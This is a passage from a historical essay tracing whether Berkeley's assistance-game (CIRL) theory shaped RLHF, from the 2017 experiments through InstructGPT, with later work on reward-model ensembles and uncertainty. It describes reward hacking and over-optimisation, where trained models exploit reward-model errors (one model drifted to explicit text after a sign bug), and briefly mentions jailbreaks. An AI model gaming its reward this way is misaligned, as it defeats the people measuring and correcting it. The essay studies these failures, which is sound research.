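- **8 June.** Hadfield-Menell presented the theory of the off switch.
- **9 June.** Leike gave his talk on general reinforcement learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues submitted the CIRL paper to an online archive the same day.

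People could come for a single talk, so the schedule doesn't show who heard whom. But according to MIRI's recap, the CIRL paper and Hadfield-Menell's talk "inspired lots of interest and discussion", and Leike and Tom Everitt of the Australian National University led investigations at the colloquium into the theory of CIRL and similar games.

At least Leike knew CIRL well a year before the 2017 paper appeared, which the paper's citations alone don't show, and Christiano had every opportunity to hear about it. This makes CIRL's absence from the paper's first version more significant. Leike and his co-authors either didn't think of it when they described related work or didn't consider it important enough to mention, and neither is what one would expect if the theory had shaped their design.

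The colloquium could have helped through its discussion of whether a machine's willingness to be corrected could be understood in terms of the value of information. Leike, Krueger and Evans all took part, and within months they had written a paper about an agent that gives something up to get information about its reward. They may well have got some encouragement from CIRL. If so, the influence reached the 2017 paper only as a suggestion for future work.

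The 2017 researchers could equally have learned of the academic work on preferences at the same colloquium. Alan Fern of Oregon State University, who had helped develop the clip comparisons in 2012, spoke on the same day as Russell. His talk was about how AI systems can recognise and explain their own uncertainty, so there is no particular reason to think he mentioned the clip comparisons. But if the presence of CIRL's inventors at the same event as the 2017 researchers is evidence that CIRL influenced them, then Fern's presence is evidence that his work did too.

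MIRI's recap also mentions a project to build test environments for AI safety in the OpenAI Gym, a collection of tasks for training agents. Some of these environments illustrated semi-supervised learning, the problem of scarce feedback that Christiano was already writing about. Ideas from Christiano, Amodei and others helped start the project. So the two were already thinking about safety experiments of this general kind a year before they published one together.

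### Colleagues, funders and early readers

That same June, Christiano and Amodei published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, John Schulman and Dan Mané. They described five problems that researchers could start working on with existing systems. Two are directly relevant to the 2017 experiments: agents that exploit errors in their reward function, and the difficulty of supervising an agent when constant human feedback is impractical. The 2017 experiments look very much like an attempt to make progress on this agenda. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which two of the six researchers co-wrote, may therefore be the most direct written source for the motive.

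Schulman connects this group with Berkeley through Pieter Abbeel, since both had worked on the algorithm that trained the 2017 paper's simulated robots. Abbeel is the most direct link between the theory and OpenAI, because he helped write the CIRL paper and later listed OpenAI as an affiliation. The 2017 paper also cites work on imitation learning that he wrote with Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders. OpenAI's researchers could therefore easily have talked to someone who knew the theory.

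Christiano had the longest connection with Berkeley, and his January 2017 slides still gave it as his affiliation. But his doctorate was in theoretical computer science, specifically learning theory, according to AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. Learning theory is the mathematics of what can be learned from data, which is very different from designing robots that infer what people want. Christiano was a student at Berkeley when he wrote about the idea for the 2017 experiments, so in that sense it took shape there. Saying so would probably make people think of Russell's group, however, and Christiano's essays don't suggest that the idea came from them.

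The two groups also shared some funders. The Future of Life Institute supported early work by both the Berkeley group and Christiano, with money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy then funded CHAI, and Christiano later became one of its technical advisers. But Christiano's grant was for a project called "Counterfactual Human Oversight", in which a system would behave as its human operator would have wanted if involved. The project summary is about neither a game between a human and a robot nor uncertainty about a reward function. The funders seem to have backed several approaches to the same problem, so a shared funder is evidence that the two groups had similar concerns, but it doesn't show that they exchanged ideas.

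The acknowledgments in the 2017 paper are some evidence that the idea didn't come from Russell's group. Christiano and colleagues thanked nine people for reading drafts, none of whom had worked on the CIRL paper. If the researchers had thought of their project as an application of CIRL, it would have been natural to ask one of its inventors for comments, and Abbeel would have been easy to reach.

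Two of the readers, Pietquin and Piot, knew the older academic research from their own paper on learning from scores, and they could have told Christiano and his co-authors about work they had missed. The acknowledgments don't record what Pietquin and Piot advised, and a reader of a finished draft has little chance to change the experiments.

Evans also read a draft. In two of the Arbital essays, including the one about the delivery robot, Christiano thanked him for discussions. Evans also wrote the workshop paper with Leike and took part in the colloquium. He is the only one of the nine draft readers with documented ties to both Christiano's early thinking and Leike's. If an outsider helped shape the 2017 paper in conversation, Evans is at least as good a candidate as anyone who worked on CIRL.

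Relations with Russell's group were friendly afterwards. In December 2017, six months after the 2017 paper came out, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan helped organise a workshop called *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and Christiano gave a talk on "Learning from Human Feedback". They evidently thought his work belonged to the same subject as theirs.

### How much these contacts prove

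There was plenty of contact, so influence was possible. But very few people worked on AI safety in 2016, and a three-week event could bring a good share of them to one office. Almost any two of them would have shared a funder or a co-author, or met over lunch. We would expect to find nearly all of these connections even if CIRL had not shaped the 2017 experiments, so they are only weak evidence that it did.

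Christiano's plan seems to have been much the same before and after he heard Russell at the June 2016 colloquium. The colloquium would look important if he had favoured demonstrations before it and switched to human judgments afterwards. Leike did change direction, from abstract theory in mid-2016 to large experiments in 2017, but he moved away from the kind of mathematics in the CIRL paper and towards the kind of experiment Christiano wanted to run.

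Berkeley's work could have influenced the 2017 paper without leaving a trace. Christiano might have found the project more worthwhile because respected professors at his own university had started working on the same problem, or Leike might have been more willing to join it. Neither is implausible, and a single conversation could have been enough, but the only evidence for either is that they had the opportunity.

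### Whether RLHF would have happened anyway

The counterfactual question came up in 2023 because some people in AI safety believed that RLHF had made chatbots commercially successful and so accelerated a dangerous race. Christiano replied that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". His team had worked on it before it was commercially important, and he thought others would have done so once it became so.

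Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, disagreed. He pointed out that Anthropic was the only other laboratory focused on building more capable systems that had set up its own RLHF process before ChatGPT, and he discounted it because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano answered that he believed Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3, would have done this or something equally good. Habryka didn't accept Schulman as independent evidence, because Schulman was also motivated by safety. He wanted an example of a team that had arrived at RLHF without any connection to Christiano.

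Both men had a stake in whether someone else would have done Christiano's work, since it looks less harmful if so and Habryka's criticism is stronger if not. Habryka is right that Schulman is a poor test case, because Schulman had co-written "Concrete Problems" with Christiano. But the lack of other RLHF teams before ChatGPT doesn't show that they would never have appeared, because companies had less reason to build one before anyone had seen how popular a chatbot could be.

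They also disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT's success. Christiano thought a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect on the public. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved badly in early 2023 and which one outsider guessed had been trained without RLHF. Others replied that Microsoft might have trained it poorly. If Christiano is right, RLHF was less important to the chatbot boom than people assume, and the work that led to RLHF deserves less credit or blame for the boom.

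Christiano's claim concerns what would have happened without him and his colleagues, and Habryka's reply concerns how much depended on them. Neither man was talking about assistance games. To judge Berkeley's influence, we need to know what would have happened if those same people had never heard of CIRL. Christiano would still have had his plan for a learned evaluator, and he and Amodei would still have had an agenda that called for work on expensive feedback. Schulman's algorithm and the academic papers on comparisons would also have existed. It is hard to identify any part of the 2017 project that would have been missing.

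The dispute affects how much a small influence from Berkeley could have mattered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that CIRL raised the chance of the 2017 project going ahead that year from 90% to 95%. If another group would otherwise have done the same work three years later, those five percentage points brought RLHF forward by about two months on average. If nobody else would have done it for ten years, they brought it forward by six months. So if Habryka is right that RLHF depended on a few people, anything that influenced those people mattered more, though this doesn't make it more likely that CIRL influenced them.

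Removing all of Russell's work would be a much bigger change. Christiano worked out part of his position by criticising inverse reinforcement learning, and he might have reached a different one without it. It is also harder to say how many people would have worked on AI safety in 2016 if Russell hadn't made the subject respectable. Russell's career as a whole is a better argument for Berkeley's importance than the CIRL paper is.

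The move to language models probably depended more on particular people than the 2017 experiments did, because several other groups were already training agents from human feedback but had not applied it to chatbots. Christiano recalled that he intended to try the method on language models after the first project. In mid-2017, he and Alec Radford of OpenAI built a prototype, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around then, was even more convinced that language models were the right place to work. He wanted to start with RLHF and then move to *debate*, in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge. In 2018 he started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project in 2019. By Christiano's account, he and Irving both saw RLHF as a step towards methods for supervising machines more capable than their judges, and those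 methods did not come from Russell's group.

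## Whether uncertainty about reward entered the training of language models

The 2017 system had three features that a designer who took reward uncertainty seriously might include. It averaged several reward models, showed people the clips on which those models disagreed, and kept collecting judgments while the agent learned. If Berkeley's theory had shaped the method's later development, one would expect OpenAI to have kept or extended these features when it moved to language models. But by 2022 it had dropped two of them and cut back the third.

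### What the 2018 plan expected

In 2018, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published a plan that gave uncertainty a larger role than the 2017 paper had. They wanted people to keep giving feedback throughout training, and suggested that the agent help decide when it needs feedback, based on how uncertain its reward estimates are. A CIRL robot does something similar when it asks a question because the answer would help it.

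They expected better uncertainty estimates to help with three of the five main challenges they listed. Reward hacking, which later became a common reason for wanting such estimates, was not one of the three. They also doubted that the deep learning methods of the time could produce estimates good enough for an agent to handle unfamiliar situations reliably.

The plan contains the strongest evidence that Berkeley's theory influenced the method after 2017. There, Leike and colleagues wrote that CIRL includes two important insights that "also motivate our research direction". One is that a machine can pursue a reward function it can't observe, which is useful when people can't judge everything it does. The other is that alignment depends on finding efficient ways for people to communicate what they want.

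Three of the 2017 paper's authors said in 2018 that they shared a motive with the CIRL group, but did not say they had learned it from CIRL. The 2017 system already reflected both insights. They also thought solving a CIRL game was unrealistic, because nobody can prescribe how a user will behave. In the game, the human knows her own reward function, whereas real people are often unaware of some of their preferences.

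Four years later, Ouyang and colleagues followed this plan when they defined their aim for InstructGPT, which was to make models act as users intend. This is a documented link from CIRL to the models that preceded ChatGPT, but it concerns only the aim, and InstructGPT's training used none of the plan's proposals about uncertainty.

### The first language models

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) was the first OpenAI paper to apply the method to language. Christiano, Amodei and Brown, who had all worked on the 2017 paper, were co-authors. The team trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Contractors chose the best of four outputs at a time.

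Ziegler and colleagues used one reward model instead of the three in the 2017 system. They don't explain the change, but saving computation is a likely reason, since each reward model was now built from a copy of the language model.

The researchers did try continuous feedback. In some runs they retrained the reward model 19 times while the language model was learning, and in others they collected all the judgments beforehand. Continuous feedback made no clear difference on the style tasks, where 5,000 comparisons were enough either way. On Reddit summaries, contractors preferred the model trained with continuous feedback 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its table of results.

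Even so, the researchers decided against continuous feedback. Labelling, reward learning and reinforcement learning all had to run together, so a bug in one broke the whole process. Careless contractors were an even bigger problem, because the reward model had often learned from their answers before anyone noticed. The models trained on 60,000 comparisons mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the researchers had never told contractors to penalise it. Contractors could also work quickly if they mainly checked for copying.

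The researchers planned to collect judgments in batches instead, and noted that established methods for choosing informative questions would suit this. In this case, continuous feedback failed because contractors' work needed checking, a practical problem that CIRL leaves out.

One training accident resembled the problem in the Off-Switch Game. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward, and its effect on another part of the training kept the text fluent. Contractors had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else. This happened overnight, and the researchers found out only when training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like the cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the line. This would give people an off switch, but it would not give the model an incentive to allow its use. Reward uncertainty might not have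 helped, because the same kind of error could also reverse what a CIRL robot infers.

### Summaries and instructions

In the next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues worked only on summaries and moved "entirely to the offline setting". They sent large batches of comparisons to contractors, retrained their models on everything collected so far, and repeated the process. They also trained the contractors more carefully and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Contractors then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the researchers agreed with one another.

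The results were much better. Contractors preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written summaries of the same posts 61% of the time. For a model more than five times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

Stiennon and colleagues trained between three and ten versions of each reward model, because the order of the data and the random starting values affected the results. They then kept only the version that best predicted human choices. They could have used the versions as an ensemble, by averaging their scores or measuring how much the scores differed. They also had no systematic plan for which models' summaries to show people, and chose what seemed best at the time.

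InstructGPT used the same general method in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model, even to train the 175-billion-parameter language model, because this saved computation and larger reward models were sometimes unstable. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and most of the answers came from models trained only by imitation.

Ouyang and colleagues also split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models that each left one group out. These models predicted the choices of the contractors they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. The researchers used this test to check that the method generalised to new people. They did not use the differences between these reward models to train the language model.

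| Work | Reward models | How researchers chose questions | When people gave feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Average of three | Disagreement among the models | Throughout training |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | One | Samples from the language model | Throughout training in some runs, beforehand in others |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | The best of three to ten | No systematic plan | In large batches |
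| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | One | Several answers per prompt, mostly from imitation-trained models | Mostly before reinforcement learning |

The people responsible knew about the missing features, since Christiano worked on all four projects and Leike rejoined him for the last. They seem to have dropped the ensemble and continuous feedback because simpler methods worked well enough and were easier to run.

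### What the penalty for drifting does

The language-model papers added one protection that the 2017 system didn't have, the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the version that Ziegler and colleagues used, the total reward for giving answer y to prompt x is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) )

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, and ρ is the probability that the starting model would have given it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm's average over the answers of the model in training is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

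Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their main runs. If training makes a summary a thousand times more likely, the logarithm of that ratio is 6.9, and multiplying it by β gives a penalty of 0.35. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.35 in the reward model's score corresponds to a prediction that about 59% of people would prefer that summary. A fairly small predicted improvement can therefore offset the penalty for a very large change in what the model writes.

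For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues maximised

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ) ] + γ × average of log π(web text)

where ρ is now the model that had learned from the contractors' written answers. The last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary web text. They added it because training on human preferences had made the model worse at some other tasks, such as translation.

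The penalty matters because reward models make mistakes about unusual text. Ziegler and colleagues showed that the best possible policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

ρ(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

Suppose a sensible answer scores 1, and a nonsense answer, which the starting model had a one-in-a-million chance of producing, scores 10 by mistake. The trained model produces the nonsense about 0.8% of the time with β at 1, and 98.5% of the time with β at 0.5. Without a penalty, it produces only the nonsense. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty from their model trained to write cheerful text, it wrote things like "These These These sound flowed instantly".

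Stiennon and colleagues tested the effect of weakening the penalty. At first people liked the summaries more. With further optimisation they liked them less, even though the predicted scores kept rising, and eventually people thought the summaries with higher scores were worse. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

This protection partly serves the same purpose as reward uncertainty. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that it keeps the model from producing text too different from what the reward model saw in training. The scores are least reliable on such text. The cautious robot in Inverse Reward Design avoided unfamiliar ground for much the same reason. Both methods also discourage unfamiliar choices that would be excellent.

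But the penalty depends only on how unusual an answer is. It treats two answers alike if they are equally rare and have the same score, even if there is good evidence about one and none about the other. It also does little about a common answer that the reward model overrates. And it gives the model no reason to ask a question or to let someone overrule it.

The formula for the best policy looks like a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. However, the formula assigns probabilities to answers, whereas a CIRL robot assigns them to what a person might want.

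Ziegler and colleagues credited the penalty to two papers by Natasha Jaques and others, one from 2017 that rewarded a program for following the rules of music theory and one from 2019 that trained a system for conversation. None of the four people who wrote the CIRL paper worked on either. The penalty wouldn't have made much sense for the robots and Atari players of 2017, because they began by acting at random. A language model starts out able to write fluent text, which is worth preserving.

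### Attempts to bring uncertainty back

Researchers outside these projects soon tried to restore the ensemble. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) wanted to use it to choose questions and to make training more cautious. The paper was a direct collaboration between Berkeley, where Gleave was based, and DeepMind, which Irving had joined from OpenAI.

Gleave and Irving trained several reward models on different samples of the data, each with a different random starting point for its final layer. Their average prediction was well calibrated, so an answer given a 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time. But the disagreement among the models was only weakly related to their errors, probably because they all began from the same language model and made the same mistakes. Gleave and Irving suggested training several language models from scratch,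 which would cost far more.

Later experiments tested whether an ensemble could at least reduce over-optimisation. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the researchers replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model so they could measure true quality cheaply. They compared three ways of combining the ensemble's scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average.

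Suppose three reward models score one answer 9, 8 and 1, and all three score another answer 5. A system that uses the average score chooses the first answer, because its average is 6. A system that uses the lowest score chooses the second, because the first answer's lowest score is 1. A system that subtracts a tenth of the variance from the average also chooses the second. The first answer's variance is about 12.7, which reduces its score to about 4.7, while the second answer's scores don't vary, so it stays at 5.

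The researchers tested these rules in two settings. In the first, the system generated up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and picked the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but the plain average did when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In the second, the language model learned from the scores by reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small drift penalty.

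These results don't fit the CIRL theorem very neatly. Under the theorem, a robot with nothing more to learn should act on the average, but this assumes that the robot's belief fairly summarizes the evidence, and a few similar networks don't provide such a belief. The cautious rules are closer to the worst-case planning in Inverse Reward Design.

The computation required is less of an obstacle than it was. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one network with three final layers protected against over-optimisation about as well as three separate networks. However, the gold model, which stood in for human judges, was a larger version of the model being tested, so the experiment couldn't have detected any mistakes the two shared. People might have judged the answers differently.

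An ensemble measures uncertainty that comes from what the reward models haven't learned, but uncertainty also comes from disagreement between people. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, handled the two separately. Their reward model predicts a distribution of scores to account for differences in people's preferences, and they used an ensemble of such models to find unreliable predictions. They found that predictions with lower uncertainty were far more reliable.

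*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) has the closest ties to Berkeley's theory. It studies *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's judgments but is missing from the reward model's input. Suppose half the contractors grade for helpfulness and strongly prefer an answer that explains how to pick a lock, while the other half grade for safety and strongly prefer a refusal. The vote is a tie, so an ordinary reward model would score the two answers as equal, just as it would if nobody could tell them apart.

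Their method instead estimates a range of possible values for each answer. In this example, the lock-picking answer should have a wide range, with very low values from the contractors who grade for safety. A cautious system could then avoid it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also linked hidden context to *jailbreaks*, in which users get a model to answer requests it has learned to refuse. They did not establish when comparisons contain enough information to estimate the ranges accurately.

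This is good evidence that Hadfield-Menell continued to work on uncertain rewards and applied the idea to RLHF. But this work came after ChatGPT and proposed a change to standard practice. Most developers don't seem to have made such a change. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), most approaches still use reward models that give a single estimate. It compared common ways of measuring uncertainty and found that the model's size and initialization affected performance most, and that most earlier work could have benefited from different design choices.

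Some developers have removed the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the same formula for the best policy. Solving it for the reward gives β log(π / ρ) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, which cancels when two answers are compared. A developer can therefore train the language model directly on people's choices. This method is simpler, and the model doesn't have to generate new answers during training, so it is easy to train on a fixed set of judgments. In an assistance game, by contrast, the machine keeps learning from the person as it works.

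### Assistance games as an alternative to RLHF

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues instead tried to make assistance games practical. Their *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains an assistant to help someone build structures in Minecraft. The assistant isn't told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures the person wants to build.

They started from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which plans by searching through possible future moves. They added a neural network that predicts what the person will do next and how valuable the results will be. This lets the assistant act while still unsure of the goal and revise its plan as the person builds. The assistant did better than those trained by imitation or by standard reinforcement learning without planning. In a test with people, it reduced the number of actions they needed to take.

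Laidlaw and his co-authors present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, as they did in their 2024 paper. That doesn't rule out an earlier influence, but they also describe their method as the first scalable way to solve assistance games. OpenAI had been using RLHF in products for years by then, so it can't have been applying a working method from Berkeley.

Hadfield-Menell and Dragan also helped write a long critique of RLHF that Stephen Casper and colleagues published in 2023. It separated the problems that better versions of RLHF might fix from more fundamental ones that call for other methods.

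Some Berkeley researchers have joined the laboratories. Shah went to DeepMind after finishing his doctorate in 2020, and by early 2024 Dragan was leading work on AI safety and alignment there. But OpenAI had already published its first two language-model papers when Shah finished his doctorate, and Dragan moved after ChatGPT's release, so neither move is likely to have affected the method OpenAI developed between 2017 and 2022.

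People who know the theory disagree about whether it will matter to deep learning. Laidlaw and his co-authors argue that their results make assistance games a practical way to train assistants. Their system also partly answers one of the objections in DeepMind's 2018 plan, because it predicts how people behave instead of requiring them to follow a prescribed strategy. The former CHAI intern mentioned earlier came to the opposite view.

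So far, the sceptics have the better case on language models. In Minecraft, the researchers can list the possible blocks and check whether a structure matches the goal, but nobody has a comparable list of what a person might want from a conversation. Developers have also found ways to rely less on human judgments, by having AI systems make some of the comparisons or by rewarding answers that a program can check, which leaves the model no human preference to be uncertain about.
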